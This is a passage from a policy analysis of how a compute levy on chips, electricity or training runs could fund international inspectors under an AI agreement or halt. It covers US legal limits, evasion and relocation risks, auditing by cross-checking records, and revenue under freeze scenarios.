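Under direct billing, the money would never enter the Treasury, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop the payments. It can stop dues by not appropriating money for them. This matters because a spending bill before the House in 2026 contained no money for the UN's regular budget and cut assessed UN funding by $1.8 billion, according to the Congressional Record.

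The U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations; payment of expenses* also limits US payments to the UN or any affiliated agency to 25% of that organization's assessments. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so it would owe $360 million of a $500 million budget but could pay only $125 million. If the other members covered the gap, their fee would rise from $12.50 to about $33.50 per H100-equivalent, while American operators would pay about $4.30.

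The oil-spill funds once made a similar adjustment. When their supplementary fund first charged contributions, Japan accounted for 31.64% of the reported oil, but a temporary cap held Japanese companies to 20% of the total, and companies elsewhere paid the difference. Spreading 11.64% among many payers is much easier than spreading 47%. It would be better to avoid the limit. The law exempts the IAEA by name, so Congress could exempt an AI body too, or the treaty could create the body outside the UN system. Billing companies directly would probably also avoid the limit, because the money would come from them.

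Other laws target UN taxes specifically. In 1996 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, suggested that members consider new sources of revenue, including levies on currency trades and fossil fuels. He told the BBC that one advantage would be that the UN was no longer "under the daily financial will of the Member States". The Congressional Research Service's *Global Taxation and the United Nations* (2002) recounts that Congress reacted by barring voluntary US contributions to the UN if it taxed any American. The President also had to certify, 15 days before each payment, that the UN was not trying to do so. Congress attached this condition to the foreign aid budget each year from fiscal 1997 through at least 2002. Such conditions lapse unless Congress renews them.

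A 2001 provision with no end date, still in the U.S. Code, forbids the UN to use American money to promulgate or enforce a treaty that would let the UN or its affiliates tax "any aspect of the Internet" or international currency transactions. A fee on chips in a data center is hard to describe as an internet tax, but a levy on accelerator-hours that customers rent online could more easily be called one. This is another reason to base the levy on installed chips.

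Congress may add more restrictions. The *UNtaxed Act* (2025), introduced in the House in October 2025, would bar the UN and its affiliates from imposing any tax or fee on American citizens or companies unless the Senate had consented to the agreement behind it. In November, Senator Lee introduced *S. 3276* (2025), a bill with the same stated purpose. Neither bill should block a compute levy in a ratified treaty, and a levy that Congress itself imposed would not be a UN tax.

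The UN could not impose the levy on its own authority. US government auditors concluded in 1996 that a power to tax would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify. A new treaty body would not need that amendment, because its power to send invoices would come from its own treaty.

The harder problem is political. The main argument for a compute levy is financial independence, which was also Boutros-Ghali's argument for UN taxes. The Congressional Research Service reports that opponents of global taxes object to this independence because a UN with its own income would be a step closer to world government. State collection is easier to defend in Washington than direct billing, but it gives the inspectors less protection from US pressure.

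### Ratification and the record of international taxes

In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The President could instead submit the agreement as an ordinary bill, which needs a majority in both houses but can face a filibuster in the Senate. National collection would also need a tax law, which has to start in the House, so the Senate could approve the treaty without Congress passing the levy to fund the inspectors. The treaty could guard against this by making every member liable for its assessed share until its own levy took effect. In the EU, a common excise would need the agreement of all 27 governments, although each could pass its own version.

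The closest recent test is a proposed fee on ships' greenhouse gas emissions at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. On December 4, 2026, governments again put off a decision (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia strongly opposed any mandatory price, while the EU and some Pacific states supported one (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026). The fee cannot start before 2029. Zaritsky and Patrick (*Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026) describe the US attempts to disrupt the plan as a test of whether multilateral institutions can defy Washington.

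A compute levy would need US participation because most of the chips are in the United States, whereas a shipping fee could in principle go ahead without it because most of the world's merchant ships are registered in other countries.

The United States has also resisted agreements under which each country keeps its own revenue. More than 140 countries had committed to a deal on taxing multinational companies. Windfall Trust notes that the deal's minimum tax is now going ahead without covering American multinationals, and that US objections have stalled the part that would let countries tax profits where a company's customers are.

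These precedents may overstate the difficulty. The shipping fee and the minimum tax would have imposed a cost on the United States for goals its government did not share. A compute levy would come with an agreement on advanced AI that the United States had already decided to sign. A Senate that had accepted foreign inspectors in Texas data centers would be unlikely to reject the agreement over $360 million a year.

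Negotiators should not wait for the UN tax convention, a proposed treaty on taxing companies across borders. Human Rights Watch reports that dozens of governments could adopt it in 2027 but that the United States has walked out of the talks. The convention addresses a rule in most bilateral tax treaties that a country may tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. That rule would not prevent a fixed charge per chip, because the charge is not a tax on profits and a data center is a physical presence anyway.

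The convention would matter more if the levy fell on foreign companies in the countries where their customers live. Kenya, acting on its own, collected $5 million in 2024 from a 1.5% tax on foreign digital providers. Human Rights Watch adds that US pressure has led other countries to withdraw similar taxes.

### Which country would pay

The treaty could impose the levy on each chip in the country where a company designs it, makes it, installs it or uses it. The choice would change which governments send the money, even if chip buyers bore much of the cost in every case. The table divides the lower budget of $500 million, with figures in millions of dollars. Every figure is four times as large for the upper budget.

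| | Designed | Made | Installed | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 485 | small | 360 | 225 |
| China | 15 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Taiwan | 0 | up to 450 | 5 | 3 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Gulf states | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 0 | small | 35 | 144 |

The design column uses sales in the last quarter of 2025 and leaves out the smaller designers. American companies designed 97% of the capacity counted and Huawei the rest. The manufacturing column uses TSMC's share of about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Taiwan's bill would be lower to the extent that TSMC makes these chips in Arizona.

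The American and Chinese figures for installed chips follow Epoch AI's count of chip imports. The split of the remaining 18% is an assumption, including 6% in the EU, 4% in the Gulf and 1% in Taiwan.

The figures for use are the weakest. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis finding that six large American technology companies earned nearly half their revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024. If customers for AI computing are spread the same way, Americans use about half of the 90% outside China. The table divides the other half among the remaining economies in proportion to their size. The EU produces roughly 30% of the world's output outside the United States and China, and the Gulf states produce less than 4%.

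Charging the levy at the chip design stage would make the United States pay almost all of it, and Congress would probably object. Charging it at the factory would make Taiwan pay most of it, though Taiwan might have no vote in the body it funded. Charging by use would be fairer to the United States, but tax offices would have to trace customers across borders, as Kenya has struggled to do.

Charging where chips are installed is the best choice because the money would come from the countries where inspectors have the most work, and each country's share would change as the industry moved. A one-gigawatt campus in the Gulf would hold roughly 700,000 H100s and add about $8.75 million a year to its host country's bill. Taiwan would owe little for its own data centers, and it could join under an arrangement like the one that let it into the WTO as a customs territory.

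### Charging each chip once

If members collect the levy at different points in the supply chain, two of them can tax the same chip. Suppose the United States charges $14 per H100-equivalent when a chip leaves a factory, and Japan charges the same rate when an operator installs it. Each country would collect $140,000 on a shipment of 10,000 H100s from Arizona to Osaka.

A credit removes the second charge:

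levy due = local levy − levy already paid to another member

Japan would calculate a levy of $140,000, subtract the $140,000 already paid in Arizona and collect nothing. If the American rate were $10, Japan would collect the remaining $40,000. If the American rate were $20, Japan would collect nothing and would not refund the excess, because its treasury never received the money.

Each chip would need a certificate of payment tied to its serial number. Otherwise an importer could claim credit for one payment on several shipments. The credit should cover only money that went to the oversight body. For example, an operator in Virginia could not subtract the state's electricity tax, since none of that revenue would pay for inspections.

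The oil-spill funds count the same oil again each time it arrives by sea at a port in a member state, so they are not a model here. The industry can tolerate this at half a penny a tonne.

A yearly fee on installed chips would hardly need a credit, since each chip is in only one country at a time. If an operator moved an H100 from Texas to Abu Dhabi after 200 days, the United States would charge $6.85 for those days and the United Arab Emirates $5.65 for the remaining 165. Both tax offices would know the date of the move from the advance notice that Scher and colleagues would require.

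Two countries could still charge for the same rented computing. If a German laboratory rented 1,000 H100s in Texas for a year, the operator would owe $12,500 in the United States. If Germany also charged its residents for computing they bought abroad, the operator would have to show the American levy on its invoice so that the laboratory could claim a credit.

### Checking what states report

A tax office that keeps only a tenth of what it collects for another body has little reason to collect thoroughly. The EU has this problem with customs duties, and its solution costs little. The European Commission's *The functioning of the inspection arrangements for traditional own resources* (2026) describes a team of 18 people who check how member states collect about €22.7 billion a year.

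Between 2022 and 2024 the Commission carried out 56 inspections and made 161 findings, at least 103 of which required a state to pay more. Its checks brought in more than €4 billion. Almost €3 billion of that came from the United Kingdom, in a long-running dispute over Chinese textiles and footwear that importers had declared at far too low a value. Even without this case, the team recovered far more than 18 salaries could have cost.

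Auditors would compare the return that a state files with the chip register and the sales that designers declare. Suppose a state paid for 1 million H100-equivalents while the register listed 1.2 million. At $12.50 each, the state would owe another $2.5 million. If designers had shipped 1.5 million to that state, 300,000 would be missing from the register, and inspectors would be far more concerned about those than about the $3.75 million in unpaid levy on them.

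The auditors should work separately from the inspectors and answer to the member states. Data centers would cooperate less with an inspector who might also raise their tax bill. The oversight body would also have a financial interest in finding more chips, so it should not make the final count. Conducting visits jointly with national authorities, as the EU team does, would make the audits easier for the United States and China to accept.

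States will still dispute some findings. In the EU, the Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice, as it did with the United Kingdom. No court has that authority over the United States or China, so the treaty would need an arbitration panel. The treaty should also copy an EU rule that lets a state pay under reservation and contest the finding afterwards, so that a dispute does not leave the inspectors without money.

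Experience with the oil-spill funds suggests that missing reports would be a bigger problem than unpaid bills. IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026) lists 15 member states under sanctions in February 2026. Eleven had failed to submit oil reports for more than two years, while five had contributions that were more than two years late. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2024) says that just 0.25% of all contributions ever charged were outstanding by September 2023. That figure understates the shortfall, because the funds could not bill companies for oil that nobody had reported. The members have since agreed to let the director send invoices based on estimates. An AI oversight body should have the same power from the start, with estimates based on the designers' sales figures.

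### Penalties for not paying

Interest on late payments is the obvious first step, and the EU charges it. Any further penalty should fall on the government that failed to pay, and inspections should continue. Suspending them would give a state with something to hide an easy way to avoid inspection by withholding payment.

The oil-spill funds, for example, postpone compensation to a state's own authorities if the state's reports or its companies' payments are more than two years late, until it catches up. States that break their obligations also cannot sit on the executive committee, and 36 were ineligible in February 2026. Even so, Russia and Venezuela were among the states whose contributions were more than two years overdue.

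An AI oversight body could withhold something more valuable from states that don't pay, namely the chip imports that Belfield would restrict. The Gulf states would pay promptly because they depend entirely on imported chips. If the body billed operators directly, it could also refuse to approve an operator's next training run until the operator had paid, which is leverage that the oil-spill funds lack.

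Neither penalty would work well against the United States or China, which design their own chips. If either stopped paying, the remaining members would have to cut inspections or cover the shortfall themselves.

The best protection against that is a cash reserve. The United States would pay about $30 million a month toward the lower budget, so $180 million would cover six months of missed US payments. Members could build that reserve over five years by adding 7.2% to the levy, which would raise the yearly fee from $12.50 to $13.40 per H100-equivalent.

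## Evasion and relocation

Companies can reduce what they pay through avoidance, evasion or relocation, all of which are harder to see than a state's refusal to pay. Avoidance is lawful and includes restructuring a sale, underpricing chips sold to a subsidiary, or splitting a training run to stay under a threshold. Evasion is unlawful, as when an operator leaves 5,000 chips off the register. Relocation means moving the chips or the work to a country outside the levy. Better drafting can stop most avoidance, but stopping evasion requires inspectors and penalties, and only more members, or pressure on non-members, can stop relocation.

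### The easiest response to each levy

Companies can most easily avoid a percentage levy on chip sales by underpricing sales to their own subsidiaries. Suppose a chip designer sells 10,000 H100s to its distribution subsidiary. At the market price of $25,000 each, a 0.13% levy comes to $325,000. If the designer charges the subsidiary $15,000 each instead, it owes $195,000, and the subsidiary can resell the chips at full price. A fixed charge of $14 per H100-equivalent prevents this, because the designer owes $140,000 whatever the sale price.

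Designers could still change the chip to avoid the levy. Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with US export controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the April 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A levy proportional to capacity gives designers less reason to redesign a chip, because it has no cutoff to stay under and avoiding $14 a unit would not cover the cost of a new design.

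A yearly fee on installed accelerators is hard to avoid lawfully because it doesn't depend on price or use. The easiest way to evade it is to hide chips, for example by reporting a sale to a buyer that nobody can find. The treaty could track chips by serial number and hold the last known owner liable for each one until another registered owner accepted it or an inspector confirmed its destruction. An operator that could not account for 2,000 H100s would keep owing $25,000 a year for them. That is too little to make owners careful about buyers, so the rule would also need a penalty tied to the chip's value. At 10% of the price, the same operator would owe $5 million. A shell company with no assets could ignore both the fee and the penalty, which is a reason to collect a refundable deposit when the chip is sold. A deposit of $250 per chip would cover 20 years of fees.

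The weak point of an electricity levy is its size threshold. A company that needs 60 MW could build four 15 MW data centers and stay below California's proposed 20 MW threshold. At a levy of 0.45 cents per kWh and 90% load, it would save about $2.1 million a year. Legislators could prevent this by adding up the capacity of all the sites that a company and its affiliates control. They would also have to apply the levy to electricity that companies generate on site.

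A fee on training runs is exposed to all three responses, and splitting is the simplest. Take a fee of $12.2 million per 10²⁶ FLOP on whatever exceeds 10²⁵. A developer owes $11 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If it stops and restarts the job so that it can declare ten runs of 10²⁵, it owes nothing. An aggregation rule would apply the threshold once to all linked runs:

fee = rate × (total FLOP of linked runs − threshold)

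Runs would count as linked if one starts from the model that another produced, or trains on that model's outputs. Adding up the computing in linked runs would return the bill to $11 million, but developers would argue about which runs are linked. A hospital that adapts a free model should not pay the levy on the original training, so the total should include only computing that the developer and its affiliates did or paid for. Computing they paid for should count because a developer could otherwise hire a friendly company to do the early stages.

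Training runs are also the easiest activity to move. Answering users' requests often has to happen near the users, but JLARC, which audits Virginia's government for its legislature, observed in 2024 that training does not. A developer could rent accelerators in a non-member country for 60 days and avoid a fee worth 7% of the run's cost. Members could instead charge the fee when the developer offers the finished model to their residents, but a developer that kept the model for its own use would still avoid it.

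### How many chips go missing

US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, give the best evidence of what happens when companies have a strong reason to hide chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips smugglers moved to China in 2024 (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 and compared it with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

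| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, because the two later ones build on CNAS's work. Epoch AI's central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

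Official figures cover individual cases. The largest is a US prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers. In March 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in that case (Fortune, 2026). They explicitly claim in the indictment that $510 million of the servers reached China, and other passages suggest they believe at least half did. Epoch AI added up all the public allegations, most of which no court has tested, and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, documented shipments worth only about $13.4 million, a total it considers almost certainly too low.

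A levy would give companies far less reason to hide chips than smuggling profits do. Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the original price, so a $25,000 H100 can bring an extra $12,500 to $25,000. Hiding the same chip from the levy would save $12.50 a year. If 3% of the world's chips were missing from the register, the lower budget would lose $15 million, which could be replaced by raising the yearly fee to $12.89. A levy on first sales would lose even less, because most diverted chips are first sold lawfully, and the designer would already have paid the levy on those sales.

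Companies also combine lawful and unlawful responses to the export controls. Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips abroad legally, and *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Renting abroad would not avoid a fee on installed chips if the host country belonged to the agreement, because the operator there would pay it.

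Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. It chose that figure partly because research suggests that about 25% of tax evasion is detected. At that rate, an operator hiding 10,000 H100s to save $125,000 a year should face a fine of more than $500,000, four times the savings. The fine should be much larger in practice because the operator may be hiding the chips for reasons unrelated to the levy.

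### How far data centers move for tax

Faivre and Cen warn that taxes could push computing abroad. ITIF gives the same warning but does not estimate how much investment would leave. It also notes that AI companies are already looking abroad because of resistance to data centers at home, so a levy would not be the cause of every departure that followed it.

Most of the evidence on relocation comes from US states, which compete for data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Between 38 and 40 states now do so (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*). In Virginia, the exemption saves $9 million to $15.5 million on a typical center that costs $250 million to $325 million, or 4% to 5% of the cost. Industry representatives told Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) that such exemptions were among their top reasons for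 choosing a site, along with power, land and skilled workers. California and northern New Jersey are the only leading US markets in states that tax the equipment, and both are small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and New York's banks. Expensive land and power could partly explain their size.

JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) put the tax exemption at 21% of operating costs over 20 years, a period in which operators replace their equipment several times. From this, it attributed up to 90% of the exempted centers' economic activity to the exemption. The 90% is an upper limit from a general scale that considers only costs, and JLARC warned that nobody can verify why executives choose a site. The more useful finding for a small levy is that all the executives said the exemption decided their choice when two sites cost about the same.

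The savings are large because data centers buy so much exempt equipment. Virginia's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) reports that the state's data centers saved $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 on $33.2 billion of equipment, or 5.8%. A levy for inspectors would be much smaller. JLARC found that equipment accounts for 68% of data-center investment, so a $250 million center would contain about $170 million of it. If the operator spent all of that on H100s, it would have 6,800 chips and owe $85,000 a year. Over the five years before it replaced them, the levy would total $425,000, a twentieth of what the exemption saves. Under the upper budget it would total $1.7 million, about a fifth of the exemption's value and 0.7% of the cost of the center. That could affect an operator's choice between two nearly identical sites, but it would rarely matter otherwise.

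Moving also takes time, and idle chips are expensive. At $1 per H100-equivalent-hour, a one-gigawatt campus (about 700,000 H100s) provides computing worth $16.8 million a day, so a move that delayed its opening by one day would cost more than a year's levy of $8.75 million. Under the upper budget, a delay of about two days would cost as much as a year's levy. A rate well under 1% is therefore too low to make a company move or hide chips. The fee on training runs is an exception, because it takes 7% of the cost of a run even under the lower budget.

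Better evidence on relocation may come soon, because several states are withdrawing their tax exemptions for data centers. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that this could raise the cost of new projects by 7% or more. NTU, a US taxpayers' group, argues that the exemptions are ordinary treatment of business equipment, not subsidies. Washington's governor has proposed ending that state's last exemption, and Ohio's governor has put a moratorium on the exemption there. If construction continues in Ohio without it, the worry that a 0.13% levy would cause relocation will be hard to sustain.

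### A US threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He gave no rate or starting date and said he had not yet told his own officials (Mollman, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, 2026). He singled out Google's $15 billion investment in Finland, which includes three data centers. It is unclear whether the tax would cover data centers that American companies only lease (Information Age, *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*, 2026).

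Such a tax would discourage the relocation that critics of a US compute levy fear. An American company that moved its chips to escape a fee of $12.50 would face a much larger US tax bill. The tax could also make an international agreement harder to reach. The United States would already pay most of the levy, and its share would grow if companies built at home. Governments that want data centers, such as Finland's and Australia's, might be reluctant to join an agreement whose largest member was taxing their projects. Companies also build abroad for reasons unrelated to tax. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, argued that they would be vulnerable if they kept all their infrastructure in one country.

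### Countries outside the levy

If only the United States, China, Taiwan and the EU joined, the lower budget would lose about $55 million, or 11%, based on estimates of where chips are installed. The fee for operators in member countries would rise from $12.50 to about $14, which members could easily afford. A bigger problem is that inspectors would not see the chips in countries that stayed out, and operators could install new chips there.

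Members could charge companies based in their territory for the chips they own anywhere. Trump's threat relies on the same ownership link. An American company with 100,000 H100-equivalents in a non-member state would owe the US tax office $1.25 million a year and would have to declare where the chips were. The declaration would be more useful to inspectors than the money. The rule would not apply to a company based in the non-member state that bought its own chips.

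Members of an AI agreement could use their control over chip supply to collect the levy from buyers in non-member states. On November 19 the United States introduced licensing requirements for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. The rules also restrict data centers abroad from giving Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing. Members could similarly license chips only to buyers who register them and pay the levy. This works only while members make nearly all advanced chips, as they currently do.

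### Checking the bases against one another

A treaty would charge only one of the four bases, but its auditors could collect and compare figures on all four. The number of chips designers sold to an operator should match the number on the register. The registered chips should account for the metered electricity, and the declared runs should fit within the hours those chips could have operated. A large gap would prompt an audit.

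Suppose an operator has registered 50,000 H100s at one campus. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, with cooling included, the most electricity they should use in a year is:

50,000 chips × 1.4 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 613 million kWh

The utility reports 700 million kWh.

| Record | Amount | H100s implied |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' sales to the operator | 50,000 chips | 50,000 |
| Chip register | 50,000 chips | 50,000 |
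| Electricity over the year | 700 million kWh | At least 57,100 |
| Declared runs and other logged work | 322 million accelerator-hours | At least 36,800 |

The sales match the register, and 50,000 chips could easily have done the logged work, but the site used enough electricity to run about 7,100 more H100s around the clock. The explanation may be innocent, such as ordinary servers on the same meter. If the figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed a cooling overhead of 10% and this site's was 25%, the difference would account for nearly the whole gap. Auditors would have to visit to find out.

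If the extra chips exist, the unpaid levy is only about $89,000 a year. At 40% of peak speed, however, 7,100 H100s could reach the treaty drafts' ceiling on a single run, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about four days, and could perform about 90 times that much computation in a year. The levy's records are therefore more useful for verification than for recovering unpaid money. Since tax offices normally keep returns confidential, the treaty would have to let auditors report such gaps to the inspectors.

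Small clusters would still go undetected. Auditors cannot visit every site whose figures are slightly off, so they would have to tolerate some error. A 5% tolerance at this campus would be enough to hide 2,500 H100s, which could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Metering the accelerator rooms separately would narrow the margin.

Investigators have already used comparisons like these to decide where to look. Grunewald reports that the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. A Bangkok company also reportedly received servers that would have needed over 100 MW of data-center capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Neither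 comparison proves that anyone smuggled chips.

A company that wants to hide a training run from the agreement will also hide it from the levy. If it obtained chips outside the register, generated its own power and declared nothing, every record would be zero and comparing them would show no gap. The method depends on someone other than the company, usually the chip designer or the electricity utility, keeping at least one of the records. Those records are strongest for American chips installed abroad, because the designer and the operator report to different governments. When a Chinese operator installs Huawei's chips, the Chinese government collects all the figures, and foreign auditors could check them only by visiting or by estimating Huawei's output themselves.

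## Revenue when a halt shrinks the industry

A halt would give inspectors more work and leave the levy with less to tax. Under an agreement that only requires reports, a small staff can review declarations and check a sample of them. Under a ban on large training runs, inspectors have to convince both the United States and China that nobody is secretly doing one. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would have them determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, track new chips from the factory, and look for forbidden research through interviews and whistleblowers. Spending would probably be closer to $2 billion a year than to $500 million. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, so the funding would have to last as long.

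### Three kinds of halt

The revenue left after a halt depends on what the halt stops. Suppose levy rates stay at the level that raises $500 million today, and owners retire 15% of their chips each year. New chips need half as much electricity per unit of computing as the ones now installed.

Under slower growth, designers keep selling 36 million H100-equivalents a year, the estimated pace of autumn 2026, and developers declare the same runs each year. Under a freeze, sales of new chips stop at once, existing chips keep working, and training shrinks along with the stock. Under a ban on large runs, no training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and chip sales fall by half (a guess) because developers no longer buy chips for frontier training.

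| Base | Slower growth | Freeze on new chips | Ban on large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $500m, then $500m | 0, then 0 | $250m, then $250m |
| Accelerator-hours available | $875m, then $1,890m | $425m, then $220m | $650m, then $1,060m |
| Electricity at AI-focused sites | $650m, then $1,060m | $425m, then $220m | $540m, then $640m |
| Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | $500m, then $500m | $425m, then $220m | 0, then 0 |

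Each cell gives yearly revenue after one year and after five years. A freeze ends the chip levy immediately, although some 40 million H100-equivalents would still be running and would still need monitoring. A ban on large runs immediately ends the fee on them, and charging for the smaller runs that remain legal would not replace that revenue. Epoch AI thought 324 models were likely to exceed 10²³ FLOP. Even if that many runs reached the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, a fee of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP would raise only $32 million.

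Levies on hours and electricity hold up better because most computing has little to do with frontier training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used no more than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of that went to serving users or running experiments. Chips no longer needed for training would probably be put to other uses. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

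Sales could fall by more than half. Investors pay for data centers partly because they expect better models, and a ban would remove that expectation. A stricter halt that also limited the use of existing models would reduce computing hours and electricity use too.

### A yearly fee on registered chips

A registration fee would charge operators each year for every chip on the treaty's register. It would start out identical to the levy on hours available, but it would continue after inspectors sealed an out-of-service chip and stop only when an inspector confirmed that the chip had been destroyed. If customers left during a halt and operators had half their chips sealed, the hourly levy would lose half its revenue while inspectors still had to check the seals.

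The fee depends on the size of the installed stock, for which there are two recent estimates. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Adding estimated sales of about 22 million over the following three quarters gives at least 37 million by the end of September. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a July count in which Epoch AI attributes 12 million H100-equivalents, about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, to more than 60 very large sites. That implies a total of about 44 million, which may be too high because some of those sites are still under construction.

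The working figure of 40 million lies between the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chips can take weeks or months to go into service after delivery, so a register of installed chips would also lag slightly behind the sales figures.

At 40 million, the lower budget needs $12.50 per H100-equivalent; at 44 million it needs $11.36. In a freeze, the fee has to rise as chips retire:

fee after *t* years = budget ÷ (40 million × 0.85ᵗ)

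| Years into a freeze | H100-equivalents left | Fee for $500 million | Fee for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 million | $12.50 | $50 |
| 1 | 34.0 million | $14.71 | $59 |
| 2 | 28.9 million | $17.30 | $69 |
| 3 | 24.6 million | $20.35 | $81 |
| 4 | 20.9 million | $23.95 | $96 |
| 5 | 17.7 million | $28.17 | $113 |

After five years, 44% of the chip stock is left. If the halt also pushed the budget from the lower figure to the upper one, the fee would rise ninefold, from $12.50 to $113. The fee would still be less than half a percent of the price of an H100, and about 1.3% of what the chip would earn in a year at $1 an hour. The chip would probably earn more than that once nobody could buy a new one.

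The 15% annual retirement rate is the weak assumption. It implies that chips last almost seven years on average, while Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six. Owners who cannot buy replacements would presumably keep old chips longer, so seven years is plausible in a freeze.

But chips of similar age tend to fail or become uneconomic at about the same time, and roughly 60% of this stock is less than a year old because capacity sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If every chip lasted exactly six years, 84% of the stock would remain after four years, 60% after five and none after six. A halt meant to last decades therefore has to allow replacement chips, which would keep the fee near $12.50, or oversight will need another source of funding.

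A later halt would start with a larger stock of chips. *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter, quotes a July 2026 *New York Times* article in which Epoch AI counts about 20 million physical AI chips, with 200 million expected by the end of 2028. If the stock grew tenfold before a halt, the opening fee would be about a tenth as high.

### Ordinary swings in chip sales

Chip revenue is erratic even without a treaty. Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue fell 20% in the six months to April 2019, from $792 million to $634 million, because large cloud companies paused their buying. It rose 141% in the quarter to July 2023. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that sales of capacity have grown more slowly since that surge. A single company can move the total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom doubled its shipments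 of TPU capacity in one quarter. Government decisions, such as the April 2025 ban on H20 exports to China, also cause swings.

If chip sales fell by 20% for a year, a fixed levy on them would raise $400 million instead of $500 million. The installed stock would change less, reaching about 63 million H100-equivalents after a year instead of 70 million, and a fixed registration fee would still collect far more than the budget. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so for now the practical problem with a fixed fee on installed chips would be collecting too much.

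### Resetting the rate

A yearly reset handles both too much revenue and too little:

rate = (budget + reserve top-up) ÷ expected base

For example, the fourth year of a freeze opens with 24.6 million H100-equivalents. With a budget of $500 million and a reserve top-up of $36 million, the fee is $21.82 per H100-equivalent. If the register holds 10% fewer chips than expected, the fee raises $482 million. The reserve covers the missing $18 million, and officials add that amount to the next year's top-up.

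National legislatures would have to write the formula into law to avoid a new vote on the levy every year, and they would want to cap it. The levy would not reach a cap of $250 a year, or 1% of the price of an H100, until about ten years into a freeze, even under the upper budget.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar formula. It recovers most of its budget from license holders, so each reactor closure leaves fewer operators to share the bill. In 2019 Congress capped the yearly fee per reactor. AI companies would ask for a similar cap as their fees rose, and the request would be fair if the budget had not been cut as the number of chips fell.

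### Reserves, guarantees and loans

The size of the reserve depends on the base. A body funded by registration fees needs about $180 million to operate for six months without US payments. It needs another $75 million in case a freeze begins just after the rate has been set, because the old rate would raise only $425 million on the smaller stock. The two amounts together equal about half a year of the lower budget.

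In a freeze, resetting the levy rate could not help a body funded by chip sales. It would have to rely on its reserve until its members had legislated a different levy. Covering two years would require a reserve of $1 billion. Saving that over five years would raise the levy by 40%, from $14 to about $20 per H100-equivalent.

Both figures are too small if the halt quadruples spending. At $2 billion a year, $255 million would last less than seven weeks. The treaty should therefore reset the fee on the day the halt begins, when the stock of chips is at its largest and $50 per H100-equivalent would cover the upper budget.

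The reserve should be in short-term government bonds. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to impose costs on financial markets, and a fund that held shares in AI companies would lose value just when inspectors needed the money. Members should also have no right to reclaim an unspent balance, a right that UN members had until June 2026.

A floor of assessed contributions would protect against a collapse in revenue that a reserve cannot cover. Members could promise to make up any shortfall below, say, 80% of the budget. If a freeze ended a levy on chip sales, they would owe $400 million. Under a scale like the UN's, which caps each member's share at 22%, the United States would pay $88 million of that, compared with about $360 million under a levy on installed chips. It would therefore gain financially if the levy failed, and the other members would lose. Negotiators could avoid this by setting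 each state's share of the floor equal to its share of registered chips on the day the halt began, but the United States could pay that share only if Congress had lifted or avoided its 25% limit.

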